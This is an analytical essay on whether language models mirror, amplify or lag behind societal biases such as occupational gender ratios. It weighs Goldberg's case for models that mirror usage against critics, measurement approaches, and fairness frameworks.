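# Do Language Models Reflect Society's Biases or Amplify Them?

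## What would it mean for a model to reflect, amplify or lag behind society?

A language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, called the training corpus, and can then generate text of its own. The patterns it learns include social ones. If "engineer" appears with "he" far more often than with "she" in the corpus, a model that predicts words well will tend to write about engineers as men. Researchers usually call such patterns bias. In statistics, bias is a gap between an estimate and the true value; elsewhere it usually means unfair treatment. Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, complain that research on language models uses "bias" in both senses, so the word can refer to different things in two papers.

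Some people hold the mirroring view, that a model should describe language and society as they are and change only when they do. Critics reply that the text models learn from is a skewed and partly old sample, and that training skews it further. The two views came into direct conflict in 2021, when the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg criticised a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Much of the disagreement is factual, but evidence could settle it only once it is clear what the model is supposed to mirror and what would count as a distortion.

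Most of the examples below concern women and men in occupations, because governments count workers and a model can be compared with those counts. The most common comparison is with the yearly figures of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those figures record only two genders, so the studies that rely on them have the same limit.

### From the world to the reader

Bias can enter or change at every step in producing and reading a chatbot's answer. People write about the world, and developers collect part of that writing as a training corpus. They use the corpus to train a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They then turn the base model into an assistant by post-training, which means further training on example answers, preferences or rewards. Finally, someone reads what the assistant produces.

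Text already differs from the world it describes, because writers leave out what everybody knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a study of what models learn about colour, traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim on how much information speakers give. The result is known as reporting bias. Writers also discuss unusual events at length, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out, so frequency in text is a poor guide to frequency in the world. With occupations, the effect could run against the stereotype, because a writer may specify "male nurse" but leave the sex of a female nurse unmentioned. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, however, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large models of the day, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds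 of reporting bias, those that come from which words happen to appear near each other.

A training corpus contains only what people wrote down, what the collectors could reach and what their filters let through, and some of it is decades old. A base model trained on that corpus may not reproduce its proportions exactly. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared an open corpus, Dolma, with the base model OLMo 7B and found that the model followed the corpus closely but under-represented women further. Post-training can have the opposite effect. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed a later model of the same family through each stage and found that the odds of it making a character a woman rose every time, although the most male occupations stayed the most male.

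People who read a model's output then influence society when they hire, choose careers and write new text. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes the whole process as a cycle because decisions influenced by models change the world that the next data come from.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested three programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers wrote sentences about people in 60 occupations, such as a paramedic who treats a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", then varied only the pronoun and checked whether the programs still linked it to the right person. Human readers had almost no trouble with these sentences. Women were 38.5% of managers in US labour statistics, but only 5.18% of mentions of a manager were female in the web news word counts that the programs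 drew on, and the programs identified no managers as women.

Most of that fall, the drop from 38.5% to about 5%, was already present in the text before any program used it. The rest occurred because a program that must give a single answer can turn a difference in percentages into all or nothing. These programs were much simpler than present-day language models, and "manager" is one occupation out of 60, so the sizes of the drops do not carry over to today's models, but losses could still occur at successive stages.

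### Facts, beliefs and usage

The 38.5% and the 5.18% measure different things, and a model could match either. It might reflect facts (such as the share of nurses who are women), beliefs (what people think that share is) or usage (how often "nurse" appears with "she"). A model that accurately reflects one of these may not reflect the others.

*The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) gives an example from word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. In such a system, "woman" lies near "homemaker" and far from "computer programmer". This accurately reflects how people use the words but misrepresents what they mean, because nothing in the meaning of "woman" has to do with homemaking.

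People's beliefs about the share of women in different roles track the real shares fairly closely. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, took estimates that 281 English speakers had given for 422 roles and looked for the real shares, mostly in UK government data. For the 205 roles with usable figures, the correlation between estimated and real shares was 0.849, where 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly.

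Usage is harder to measure, and studies of it conflict. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) placed the same 685 occupations on a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). US labour statistics came out at 0.08, Google Images at 0.15 and the text of Google News at 0. On a wider set of social categories, the news text was also less male than public opinion. A model that copied this text exactly would then look too female compared with both the facts and people's beliefs. Yet the news counts in the experiment of Rudinger and colleagues were more male than the labour statistics. The conflict may arise partly because the studies used different measures. Rudinger and colleagues used the percentage of gendered mentions, while Guilbeault and colleagues used the strength of association in word embeddings, stretched so that the most female category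 sits at −1 and the most male at 1. Guilbeault and colleagues report that other ways of scaling gave the same results, but a zero on such a scale still does not mean that gendered mentions are evenly split.

A study's baseline is what it compares a model's output with, and the choice of baseline can determine the study's conclusion. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, compares pictures of cleaners with a workforce that is 46% women. That figure averages janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% women, with maids and housekeepers, who are about 89% women. In pictures from the least skewed generator, 20% of cleaners were women. That is 26 percentage points below the average, but only about 9 points below the baseline if "cleaner" is taken to mean a janitor.

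Official statistics also have gaps. Garnham and colleagues found "manager" in 1,336 British job descriptions, and hardly anyone has all of those in mind when they hear the word. The same data listed 6,305 male shoemakers but described the number of women as "too small for reliable estimate", so women could have made up anywhere from none to 43% of the trade. Taking the baseline from text doesn't solve the problem. *The World of an Octopus* criticises earlier work on colour for checking models against Wikipedia word counts, which suffer from reporting bias themselves. Its own baseline came from asking people directly.

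### Shift and slope

Suppose 30% of the workers in an occupation are women. A model reflects this baseline if about 30% of the workers it describes in that occupation are women. At 20% it amplifies the male lean, at 40% it weakens it, and at 60% it reverses it. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a reversal for chefs, who were mostly women in the output of all four models tested but are 23% women in US statistics. If an occupation is split evenly, there is no lean to amplify, and any departure from an even split is a new skew. A model's output lags if it matches an earlier state of society better than the present one.

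These words describe one occupation at a time. To see a pattern across many, researchers use a distinction that Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, applied to Google's image results. A shift is a uniform over- or underrepresentation of a group in all occupations. The slope measures how steeply the output rises as the real share rises. In the simplest version, with everything in percentages:

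output = 50 + shift + slope × (real share − 50)

With no shift and a slope of 1, the model's output matches reality. A slope above 1 exaggerates existing differences between occupations, and a slope below 1 shrinks them. The table applies the formula to three invented occupations.

| Occupation | Real share of women | Shift −6, slope 1 | Shift 0, slope 1.2 | Shift −6, slope 1.2 | Shift 0, slope 0.5 |
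|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 14% | 14% | 8% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 44% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 74% | 86% | 80% | 65% |

Occupation A comes out at 14% under both a pure shift and a pure change of slope, so we can't tell the two apart from A alone. Occupation C looks perfectly accurate in the column with both faults because they cancel out. Kay and colleagues found roughly this combination in 2013. An occupation with 50% women would have had about 45% women in its image results, and there was also some sign of exaggeration. The two effects added up in male-dominated occupations and roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones.

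An average can also hide a slope that is too steep or too shallow. With a slope of 1.2 or 0.5 and no shift, the three outputs still average 50%, as in reality, so a study that reported only the average gap would find nothing wrong. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016) reanalysed the British estimates and found that the average was within 0.02 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1, but the slope was only 0.48. By its equation, people would put a role that is 10% women at about 29%, and one that is 90% women at about 67%. The high correlation had hidden this because correlation doesn't measure how steeply one quantity rises with another.

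Some of that flattening may come from the questionnaire, which offered answers in steps of ten points and perhaps discouraged extreme ones. Leaving out roles with an official share of exactly 0 or 100% raised the slope to 0.56. If the result is even roughly right, a model that repeated people's stated beliefs would make occupations look less segregated than they are, while a model with the facts exactly right would seem to amplify bias when compared with those beliefs.

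The straight-line formula can give impossible values near the ends. With a slope of 1.2, an occupation with 5% women would get −4%. Researchers therefore fit an S-shaped curve, which stays between 0 and 100%, and read the shift and slope from that. They also have to choose the point at which to measure the shift. Kay and colleagues used 50% women, while van der Linden and colleagues used the median occupation in their data, which had about 36%. Shifts from different papers are comparable only if they were measured at the same point. In the table's column with slope 1.2 and no shift, an occupation with 36% women would get 33.2%, so a study that measured the shift there would report almost three points for the same outputs.

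### Telling amplification from lag

Suppose 30% of the workers in an occupation are women today, up from 20% a generation ago. When a model describes workers in that occupation, 20% of them are women.

Compared with today's figure, the model's 20% looks like amplification, because the occupation leans male and the model makes it lean further. But 20% exactly matches the older figure, so the model could instead be out of date. The comparison with today's figure can't distinguish these accounts, because both predict 20%. A slope of 1.5 would produce it, and so would a uniform shift of −10 points. A mixture of lag and amplification is also possible. If the corpus blends old and new text and stands at 25%, a slope of 1.2 would also give 20%.

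Dated baselines for occupations with different histories can separate lag from amplification. For example, three occupations might all be 30% women now but have been 20%, 30% and 40% women a generation ago. A model that lags by a generation should give those earlier figures. A model that exaggerates present differences with a slope of 1.5 should give 20% for all three, because their histories don't affect its output. The third occupation is the most informative, because lag makes the output less male than the present and amplification makes it more male. A study that looked only at occupations women have been entering would miss this difference, because both lag and amplification make the output more male as long as men remain the majority.

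The same method works for beliefs and usage, provided the baseline has a date. Gygax and colleagues mention that people's stereotypes may themselves rest on outdated ratios, so that traditionally male jobs still seem more male than they have become. A model that learned from people with such stereotypes could match current beliefs perfectly and still lag behind the facts.

### Historical and representation bias

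Even a model with no shift, a slope of 1 and no lag may give results that many people object to. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were women. Should image results for "CEO" show 5% women? Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use the question to explain historical bias, the kind that remains even when the data are a perfect sample, because the world itself is or was unequal. They do not answer it themselves. In their view the people affected, among others, should weigh the harm, and the decision may go against data that describe the world correctly. Google, they note, had by then changed its results for "CEO" to show more women. (The 5% covers 500 very large companies, and somebody who types "CEO" may be thinking of smaller ones, so the choice of baseline comes up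 here too.)

Representation bias, by contrast, arises when some people or situations are missing from the sample or too rare in it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 45% of them from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Programs trained on it did worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from India or Pakistan. The remedy is often more data from the missing group, whereas more data on Fortune 500 companies would not have changed the 5% figure. The two kinds of bias are not always easy to separate, because a small group supplies little data even in a perfect sample, which alone may make a model work badly for that group.

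Lag can be a form of representation bias. Suresh and Guttag remark that data representative of Boston 30 years ago will probably not represent the city's population today. If old text explains the 20% in the example above, the sample doesn't represent the present. Someone who holds the mirroring view then has good reason to object, because the model fails to mirror society as it is now. Deery and Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy, which means getting right how language is used or how the world is, from normative correctness, which means matching how things ought to be. The 5% of chief executives is descriptively accurate, so only normative correctness gives grounds for changing it, and people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether it should change.

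Yun and colleagues argue that the descriptive standard isn't neutral either, because it assumes that reproducing the status quo is desirable and requires someone to choose which statistics, or whose perceptions, a model should match. This objection applies to treating labour figures as a target. It has less force against using them as a point of comparison, which is all that van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues say they want to do.

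## What is the case for models that simply mirror usage, and how good is it?

In a short online post, *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) set out much of the case for models that mirror usage. He was replying to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that models trained on huge amounts of web text absorb its prejudices and can pass them on to readers. Goldberg agreed with most of the paper and urged people to read it, but he complained that the authors assume a good model reflects the world as they think it should be. He considered it "at least as valid" to want a model that reflects language as people use it in the training corpus.

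Goldberg gives several reasons. Slurs and stereotypes are part of language, so a model that has never seen them describes language incompletely. It also couldn't detect abusive posts. Historians and social scientists who use models to compare bodies of text, or to study a society through its writing, need the prejudices left in. So does anyone who wants a story in a particular genre. Charles Bukowski wrote misogynist stories, and Goldberg asks why a model shouldn't be able to do the same. Finally, somebody has to decide which words and attitudes count as undesirable, and people disagree. He describes the beliefs behind the paper as North American and left-leaning.

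These reasons support a fairly modest conclusion. Goldberg accepts that slurs are out of place in many uses of a model, perhaps most, but he doubts that the remedy belongs in the model itself. He would rather handle the problem case by case in the applications built on top. He also suggests that there could be two legitimate kinds of language model, for different purposes. The post doesn't imply that a chatbot should talk to its users the way strangers talk to each other online.

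### The argument under the post

One dispute in the replies to Goldberg's post was over whether Bender and colleagues had prescribed anything at all. Goldberg had read their section on risks as a list of things a model must not do, such as producing the phrase "woman doctors" as often as it appears in the corpus. The next day, after talking to Gebru and others on Twitter, he added a note saying that the section might only be advice about what to watch for, in which case he saw little conflict with his own view. One commenter, deving09, said that Bender and colleagues never made the suggestions he was arguing against, and another, DeNeutoy, pointed out that their warnings are conditional.

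The text mostly supports the commenters. Its warnings are conditional: if a model trained on biased text produces text for people to read, certain harms may follow. Bender and colleagues also criticise a well-known corpus whose makers removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. They object that such a filter suppresses online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, and that filtering out marginalised groups removes text that reclaims slurs. These objections conflict with the idea that they want models to know no slurs.

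They do, however, want developers to decide deliberately what goes into a corpus and to collect no more than they can document. They also say openly that building a definition of, for example, sexual harassment into software is political, even if developers keep the old definition. Goldberg's complaint is strongest in the case of the historian, who needs a faithful copy of biased text, because the section on risks doesn't mention that need.

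A third commenter, jvasilakes, objected to the demand that authors label their view as one among several, arguing that most research on language models assumes bigger is better and nobody asks those researchers to flag that as an opinion. This is a reasonable complaint about double standards, but it doesn't establish whether mirroring is a good aim.

The most important exchange about the mirroring view took place in March and April 2021. A commenter posting as MadamePratolungo accused Goldberg of treating the part of the internet that can be scraped as a neutral record of the world. Goldberg replied that he had chosen his words deliberately. He meant only that text from Reddit, a discussion site, reflects how people write on Reddit, and that in many cases one wants to model just that. MadamePratolungo agreed that such a model would suit an anthropologist of Reddit or a screenwriter who needs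 typical Reddit dialogue, but asked what other use it had. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism and violence. Even if that accurately reflects what internet users write, it doesn't help someone who wants reliable information about two billion people.

Goldberg's examples show that some models should mirror usage, but not that the models most people talk to should. Historians, novelists and people who build abuse filters all know that they are looking at a record of usage, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants to know about the world.

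### Four steps

Goldberg never sets out a complete argument for the mirroring view. A strong version, built partly from his post, would run like this:

1. A language model's job is to describe how people use language.
2. A model trained on what people write does this accurately.
3. Developers have no standing to decide that some other usage would be better and to make the model follow it.
4. So a model's outputs should change only when society does.

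Goldberg defends parts of steps 1 and 3, but not steps 2 or 4. On step 2, he asks in his April reply whether a model accurately reflects the usage in its corpus and answers "probably not", since models likely over-represent common events and under-represent rare ones. He calls this a fault that developers should fix. On step 4, he is content for an application to block slurs long before people stop using them.

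Steps 2 and 4 depend on evidence. Step 2 is a factual claim. Step 4 is about what developers ought to do, but it is attractive only if society can change without models hindering it and models then reflect the change. Steps 1 and 3 are mostly about what models are for and who may decide, so measurements alone can't settle them.

### Describing usage and speaking for oneself

Step 1 is true of a base model in a narrow sense, because it is trained to predict what people wrote. It may not be true of everything developers make from base models. Deery and Bailey approach the question by comparing a camera with a person. We expect a camera to record what is in front of it, so a good photograph of a robbery shows the robber's face clearly. We expect a person to behave decently, and we don't excuse a sexist remark because everyone around the speaker talks that way.

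To show what happens when a camera has to meet a person's standard, they imagine the "iBlur", which blurs anything morally objectionable in a scene. It would blur the robbery, and the police would have no picture of the robber. The device would be a worse camera, and it would also hide information that people need for moral reasons. (Deery and Bailey admit that real cameras have not always been neutral either. Kodak matched skin tones in its early film printing to an image of a white model, so darker skin came out badly.)

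They argue that whether a language system should be more like a camera or more like a person depends on the application, and they illustrate this with the sentence "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave". Speech recognition software must transcribe it exactly if somebody says it. Translation software must preserve its meaning, however ugly. Image captioning software has more freedom, and it should not label a photo of a woman kitesurfing "a disobedient wife". A chatbot must never answer with the sentence when someone asks how obedient a wife should be. If someone asks what Aristotle thought, though, the chatbot may report it as his view, since people online often attribute the sentence to him.

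The chatbot's two answers draw on the same information about what people have written, but it reports a view in one and asserts it in the other. Step 1 gives a reason for models to encode this information and to report it when somebody asks. It shows that an assistant should speak the same way only if we also assume that an assistant ought to talk as people on average do. None of Goldberg's examples supports that assumption. His abuse filter is even evidence against it, because the filter has to recognize slurs to keep them away from readers.

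A defender of mirroring could reply that usage already includes rules about who says what to whom. Hardly anybody uses slurs when helping a stranger with a tax form, so a model that mirrored usage in that setting wouldn't use them either. This is a good reply about slurs, but it helps less with stereotypes, because polite people also assume that the nurse is a woman. Someone also still has to choose which setting the model should mirror. Reference librarians and anonymous forum users both write English, and usage alone doesn't tell us which of them an assistant should sound like.

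For some tasks, a corpus that matches everyday language is the wrong data. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) gives the example of question answering. Most questions that people ask in daily life are about the time or the weather, so a corpus with the same mix would not help anyone build a good question-answering system.

### Deery and Bailey's dilemma

Deery and Bailey describe a dilemma about models whose outputs are objectionable because they reflect usage accurately. If developers correct such a model, they lose accuracy and may hide useful information. For instance, when Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show more women, the results became weaker evidence that few chief executives are women. If developers leave the model alone, it may spread stereotypes to people who did not hold them before.

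It doesn't arise for every model. They separate four situations, according to whether a model is descriptively accurate and whether its outputs are normatively correct:

| | Outputs as they ought to be | Outputs not as they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate description | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| Inaccurate description | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

Utopia-land is unattainable until people stop expressing prejudice in the text that models learn from. In Fantasy-land the model doesn't reflect reality, though Deery and Bailey concede that this may sometimes be preferable, because its outputs could counter the spread of bias. Disaster-land has no advantages. The two standards conflict only in Dilemma-land.

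Anyone who argues for leaving a model alone because it is accurate must first show that it is. Deery and Bailey make this point themselves. They doubt, for example, that search engines are accurate, since the company's agenda and manipulation by skilled users both influence the results. If they are right, the dilemma doesn't apply to the "CEO" results, and Google gave up less than it seemed to.

Real cases don't fit the grid neatly, because accuracy comes in degrees and depends on the baseline. A model might describe usage on one website very well but usage across the whole population badly, which would put it in Dilemma-land for a sociologist studying that website and in Disaster-land for everybody else. Deery and Bailey allow for some of this by requiring only sufficient accuracy in the respect that matters, but people can disagree about which respect that is.

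They advise leaving the model as it is and correcting its outputs separately for each application. They compare this with orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen. The judges remain prejudiced, but the screen keeps their prejudice from affecting who gets the job.

They also think that cleaning the model itself works poorly. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to do this for word embeddings. Their method found the direction that separates "he" from "she" and adjusted neutral words such as "nurse" to lie equally far from both, while leaving words such as "queen" alone. Goldberg and Hila Gonen later concluded that the method mostly hid the bias rather than removing it.

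Correcting outputs can be superficial too, as Deery and Bailey found with Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". The software used to translate "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor", and since 2018 it has offered both "he" and "she" versions. But when Deery and Bailey translated "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back, the nurse became "she". The fix worked for a sentence on its own but failed when the gender was clear from the previous sentence. This output was wrong as well as biased, so a more accurate translation would also have removed the bias.

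Their advice is meant for a model that one group releases and many others build on, often without the first group's knowledge. It fits less well when one company makes both the model and the chatbot built on it. The company's post-training changes the model itself, so correcting the model can't be sharply separated from correcting its output.

### Is the description accurate?

Step 2 holds only if the corpus is a fair sample of how people use language and the model reproduces the corpus faithfully. Either condition could fail without the other.

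DeNeutoy raised both problems in a comment on Goldberg's post. Web text may not be a natural sample of usage, and earlier research had found that models exaggerate the patterns in their data. Bender and colleagues make the first problem a central complaint because they think web text leaves many people out. Deery and Bailey suggest that the real difference between the two sides is which usage they compare a model with. Goldberg is asking whether a model matches the usage in its corpus, while Bender and colleagues are asking whether it matches the usage of people in general, and a model could do the first without doing the second.

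On the second claim, *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) treats the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its data as a persistent myth, because developers' design choices can also increase the harm.

*Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2022) applied roughly the standard that the mirroring view recommends, though it compared models with workforce figures, where Goldberg would use text. It tested whether six models matched official Norwegian figures for women and men in 418 occupations, rather than whether they treated the sexes alike. In one test, the researchers hid the pronoun in sentences of the form "she is a nurse" and checked whether the model leaned towards the same sex as the workforce does. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the two best models scored 0.75 and the worst 0.52. One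 of the two best scored 0.84 on mostly male occupations and 0.67 on mostly female ones. None of the six represented evenly split occupations correctly.

These models were small by present standards, and a test that measures only the direction of a model's skew can't show whether the skew is exaggerated. Still, the models failed by the descriptive standard, which doesn't assume that occupations should be balanced.

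If step 2 is false, the aim in step 1 still stands, but it is much harder to achieve and doesn't justify leaving a model as it comes out of training. Anyone who wants models to describe usage should then want developers to change them, by finding better samples and correcting distortions. Goldberg accepts this when he says that developers should fix the mismatch between models and their corpora.

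### Can developers decline to choose?

The worry behind step 3 is reasonable, because people disagree about what good usage is and developers have no special authority on the question. In *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, a 2024 position paper, Poibeau makes the more general point that calling something a bias requires a norm that it departs from. Some people see associations between gender and occupation as obvious biases, but others see them differently, depending on their country, culture and politics. Poibeau concludes that no neutral norm exists and that removing bias always expresses a point of view. He adds that someone could use the same techniques to put an ideology into a model.

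But then current usage isn't a neutral norm either, as Yun and colleagues object. Poibeau doesn't conclude that developers should do nothing. He wants them to eliminate biases that break legal or ethical limits, reduce others, and publish the filters they use. The engineers, regulators and think-tank staff he interviewed wanted rules for applications and not for models, which is close to what Goldberg and Deery and Bailey suggest. (Poibeau says himself that he interviewed only a small number.)

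Rogers gives the most direct reply to step 3. She calls Goldberg's argument "completely valid" for research on a representative sample. A researcher who wants to know how Reddit users see the world should use what they share and leave the racist comments in. But GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and those users don't represent the general population, so she argues that GPT-2 can't serve as a model of language in general. She also doubts that there is such a thing as language in general, beyond the ways particular groups speak and write. For example, a corpus of "British English" collected only in London would misdescribe the rest of the country.

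Anyone who builds a model therefore has to choose whose language counts. Developers who take whatever text is easiest to get are also making that choice, but without examining it. Rogers agrees that it would be wrong to impose one set of values on everyone through the data, but she points out that this can happen just as easily when developers don't say what they have chosen. She therefore asks them to document whom a corpus represents and for what purpose. She sees legitimate uses both for convenience samples and for corpora that deliberately depict a world without racial prejudice.

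Defenders of mirroring can reply that developers could commit to a sampling rule in advance and accept whatever usage comes out, much as a polling company chooses how to draw its sample but not what answers it gets. That is different from deciding that "nurse" should go with "he" half the time. I think this is the best defense of step 3, but it needs a rule that people can agree on. Suppose 1% of a forum's members write half of its posts. A rule that counts words gives those members half of the corpus, while a rule that counts people gives them 1%. Both rules describe usage, but they could produce quite different models.

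Choosing data by hand also has risks. In a comment under Goldberg's post, romanwerpachowski warned that manual selection replaces random errors with the researchers' own prejudices. Someone who thinks Reddit is worthless will decide that a small sample of it is enough. Small data sets also leave out small groups. One widely used German credit data set has only 1,000 entries, while about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, live in Germany. A random sample of 1,000 people from Germany's population would contain, on average, fewer than one Sorb. None of this restores step 3, but it does mean that careful selection can go wrong too.

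### What you see is what you get

Using a description to make decisions also involves a choice. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) study software that makes decisions about people, such as whom a college should admit. They call what the college cares about, such as an applicant's ability, the construct space, and what it can observe, such as a test score, the observed space. Nobody sees the construct space directly, so any claim that a decision is fair needs an assumption about it. They describe two such assumptions.

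The first is "what you see is what you get". It assumes that the observations are essentially right. Formally, if d is the true difference between two applicants and d′ is the observed difference, then for every pair of applicants

|d − d′| ≤ ε

for some very small number ε. The second assumption is "we're all equal". It holds that, whatever the scores look like, different groups have almost the same spread of ability.

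Suppose a college's applicants from group A score 70 on average and those from group B score 60, with the same spread around each average. If the scores measure ability accurately, the ten-point gap is a gap in ability, and a single pass mark is fair. If the groups are equally able, the gap comes from the test or from something else that distorts the scores, and the college should admit the same share of each group, which here amounts to adding ten points to every score in group B. If the college uses a single pass mark when the groups are equally able, it will turn away people in B who are as able as people it admits from A. If it admits equal shares when the gap in ability is real, it will turn away people in A who are abler than some it admits from B. The scores are identical in both cases, so the college can't use them to determine which policy to adopt.

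Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Treating people with similar observations alike guarantees fairness under the first assumption, and treating groups alike guarantees non-discrimination under the second. Many disputes over which measure of fairness to use are therefore disputes about which assumption about the world is true. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about individual and group measures of fairness, which researchers often think conflict.

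The second assumption can also be read as a claim about what the college owes people, rather than a factual claim. On this reading, the groups may differ in ability when the college decides, but the college should act as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their schools. Better tests of ability would not refute this claim.

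The framework concerns decisions about people, not text, so it only partly applies to language models. A model's output can reflect the fact that most Norwegian nurses are women without relying on either assumption. Touileb and colleagues write that a model that reflects this fact "might not be problematic per se", but that using the disparity to reject men who apply for nursing jobs would be very harmful. Workforce figures record who does the job, and using them to judge who would be good at it requires the assumption that what you see is what you get.

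Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which this happens unintentionally. Someone searches for computer science doctoral students at a particular university, and two of the students' pages differ only in the names John and Mary. The embedding places computing terms closer to men's names, so a search engine that uses it ranks John's page higher. The embedding may reflect usage correctly, but usage has no bearing on which student is the better match.

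*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a similar example from criminal justice. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, a model trained on arrests will predict that the group reoffends more, even if it doesn't. According to a later version of Friedler and colleagues' paper, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, anyone who takes training data as given is assuming that the data contain no structural bias and that it would be just to reproduce them. This counts against the idea in step 3 that developers stay neutral if they leave the patterns alone, at least once somebody uses the model to rank, select or recommend people. It doesn't apply to Goldberg's historian, who only wants to study the data.

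### Should models wait for society?

Step 4 is the boldest part of the argument, and named people who defend it are hard to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention "one perspective" on which embeddings merely reflect society, so people should try to debias society rather than the embeddings, but they don't say who holds it. They answer that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, so less biased embeddings might help society a little, and that software should at least not make things worse. Poibeau quotes the passage and says that acting on society isn't wrong but doesn't really answer the question, because developers also bear some responsibility.

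Miessler, in *Social media and AI are mirrors that reveal our ugliness*, comes closest to step 4. He writes that the problem is that "we're ugly", not that we have good mirrors. He blames society but does not say that developers should leave models alone until society improves. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* also treats biased software as a sign of what is wrong with society, but still argues that people should stop it from treating anyone unfairly.

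The step has some merit, even without a known defender. A few unelected companies build the models that very many people use. If these companies may move usage towards what they think is better, they have a power over public language that no publisher has had. A rule that they must only follow society would take that power away. Poibeau raises a related worry about social networks, where private firms in effect set the limits of free expression, while people suspect censorship if the state steps in.

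But step 4 doesn't follow from the other three. If a model describes usage inaccurately, its outputs should change now, even if society doesn't. The word "only" in step 4 rules that out, so the argument supports at most a weaker rule that developers should correct outputs just enough to make them describe usage accurately. Even this rule doesn't cover assistants that speak for themselves, because of the gap in step 1.

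It is also unclear what it means for society to have changed, because usage never changes everywhere at once. Some people start to write "firefighter" while most still write "fireman", and both stay in use for years. Bender and colleagues point out that social movements deliberately use language to challenge dominant accounts. Someone who defends step 4 has to say how many people must have adopted a new usage before a model may adopt it, and any number favours one side of an ongoing argument.

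The remaining difficulties are empirical. A model trained on old text might not follow society even after society has changed, a danger Bender and colleagues call value-lock. And if people pick up usage or beliefs from models, then models help determine whether society changes, so having them mirror current usage until it does could delay the change. Step 4 is a cautious rule with some appeal if neither effect is large, but it would tend to preserve past usage if both are.

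Deery and Bailey suggest in a footnote that changing the world that language describes may be the best way to get models whose outputs are as they should be. People associate "he" with programmers because most programmers have traditionally been men. If more programmers were women, the association would weaken over time, and an accurate model would no longer have to repeat it. Deery and Bailey offer step 4 little support beyond this. Rather than tell developers to wait for the world to change, they would decide case by case whether an application should correct its outputs.

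## Does the text that models learn from match the society it comes from?

The view that language models mirror society assumes that their training text is a fair sample of it, and there is some reason to expect a good match. Most nurses are women, so people who write about nurses will often write "she", and their text becomes a rough record of who does which job.

Researchers have tested this mainly with word embeddings, in which words that people use in similar ways lie close together. Embeddings learn from the same kind of text as chatbots, and the associations they learn between words are easy to compare with official statistics.

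### How closely word associations follow the workforce

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings that other researchers had made from 840 billion words of web text. The method behind those embeddings counts which words occur near each other, within a ten-word window, and condenses the counts into 300 numbers per word. For each of 50 occupations, Caliskan and her co-authors then calculated

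score = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / spread

Similarity measures how closely two words' lists of numbers point in the same direction. Dividing by the spread, which is the standard deviation of the occupation's similarities to all the gendered words, puts different occupations on a common scale. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. A similar test on first names used by both sexes gave a correlation of 0.84 with 1990 census data, perhaps lower because the name statistics were old. Caliskan told Princeton Alumni Weekly that it was "astonishing how accurately these models are able to capture the world".

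The same embeddings also contained prejudices. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every stereotype they tested from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair one idea with another. For example, names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans. No statistic could make that association accurate, but an embedding stores it in the same way as the share of women among nurses, so a model that learns from the text learns both.

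*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison back to 1910. It compared nine sets of embeddings, each from the American books and other texts of a single decade, with census figures for the same decade. In every decade, occupations with more women lay closer to words for women. A stereotype that never changed would have given the same result, because nurses were mostly women and carpenters mostly men throughout the century. But the average across occupations, which leaned towards men, moved steadily towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women took up more of these jobs. A given position between the words for men and the words for women also corresponded to roughly the same share of women in an occupation in every decade. This is good evidence that writing responds to changes in society.

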